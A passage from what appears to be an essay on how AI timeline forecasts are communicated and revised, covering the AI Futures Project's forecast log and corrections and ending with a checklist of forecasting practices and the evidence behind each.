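- Treat the general move towards earlier forecasts as real evidence, though not as proof that transformative AI is imminent.
- Do not wait for experts to agree, because they may go on disagreeing until the events themselves settle the matter.
- Give priority to investments that are useful in many scenarios, and begin with whatever can be ready soon.
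- Let different kinds of policy respond to different evidence.

Finally, a forecaster could tell each audience which of its decisions the forecast affects. Security measures should respond to what AI has shown it can do, including in systems that companies have not yet released. Support for research should continue whatever the forecasts say, because stopping and starting is expensive. Help for workers can wait until there are signs of job losses or falling wages, provided that governments have already set up the programmes to deliver it. Only some of these decisions require an estimated date, and none requires an exact one.

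Sarma and colleagues rate specific dates as a weak signal and the direction in which forecasts are moving as a strong one. They also rank growth in computing power and investment highly. This is a reason to begin a briefing with the trend and give the median date later. But many forecasters share data, friends and incentives, so their dates may move together even if they are wrong.

The report is less clear about what should happen when AI passes a milestone. It recommends agreeing in advance on events that would prompt a reassessment, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own or automating more than half of AI research. But it also warns against automatic responses, since AI has already passed many remarkable milestones without much change in policy. Officials could follow both recommendations by committing to review their plans after a milestone without committing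 to a fixed response. Even that would be an improvement if past milestones led to no review.

Forecasts can also help people coordinate. Sarma and colleagues cite Moore's law, which began as an observation about how fast computer chips were improving and became a target. Chip companies believed they would fall behind if they did not keep up with it, and they used it to plan their research together. A shared AI timeline could speed up AI in the same way, but forecasters could also publish dates by which particular safety measures need to be ready. Those dates would give safety researchers and regulators a schedule of their own.

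### How to revise

Old forecasts keep circulating after forecasters have changed their minds, and a forecaster who revises only after a missed date can seem to be making excuses. The AI Futures Project has tried to avoid both problems. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues said they were tentatively planning to update their forecasts every quarter, and reminded readers that they had promised to revise them in both directions. Regular updates make it harder for forecasters to stay silent when new evidence counts against their earlier forecasts.

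The group's log of Kokotajlo's and Lifland's past medians also gives sources, and reasons for many of the changes. It lists Kokotajlo's median for AGI as roughly 2070 in 2018 and 2050 in early 2020. By November 2020 he gave about a 50% chance that events would be past the point of no return by 2030, and by the end of 2022 his median for AGI was 2027. The log shows that his short timelines were fairly recent and that the later move to 2030 was small in comparison. It also makes him look changeable, and a hostile reader could quote any of the dates against him.

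People can still misreport a clearly documented forecast if they see something else first. The new model's website displayed Lifland's figures by default, with an explanation of whose they were, but newspapers attributed them to Kokotajlo. The AI Futures Project then made Kokotajlo's estimates the default and added a paragraph to the foreword of *AI 2027* about how uncertain the authors had been.

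In August the group made a more important correction. Some members had been forecasting what would happen if AI advanced as fast as was technically feasible, but the group's supplementary material implied that the dates allowed for non-technical delays such as government intervention. The AI Futures Project decided that all its forecasts would assume the fastest feasible progress. This makes it easier to tell a successful warning from a bad forecast, because a forecast doesn't count as wrong if governments deliberately slow AI down. But forecasters can also use this assumption to excuse almost any missed date, since there will usually have been some regulation or delay to blame. They should say beforehand what would count as a slowdown.

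### A checklist for forecasters

Here "tested" means that an experiment or survey has measured the effect, not that the practice has worked for AI forecasts in particular.

| Practice | Status | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the question in more than one way | Tested | In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a change of wording doubled the time to the 50% date |
| Print the definition beside the date | Untested | Definitions change experts' answers, but it is unclear whether printing them helps readers |
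| State probabilities | Tested for weather | LeClerc and Joslyn found that they increased trust and compliance |
| Add a recommendation to the probability | Tested in a decision game | The combination had most of the advantages of each |
| Leave out the date when addressing the public | Partly tested | Menon and Zhang found that different dates did not change support for policies |
| Ask readers not to spread a simplified version | Untested | Cotra tried it, and the median spread anyway |
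| Write the one-sentence version yourself, with a range | Untested | None |
| Put the weakest important assumption next to the date | Untested | Critics found Cotra's, but most readers remembered only the date |
| Say which decisions depend on the date | Untested | Sarma and colleagues recommend it |
| State what the forecast assumes about policy, and what would count as a slowdown | Untested | The AI Futures Project has adopted the first half |
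| Revise on a schedule and keep a public log | Untested | The AI Futures Project does both, but newspapers still confused its dates |
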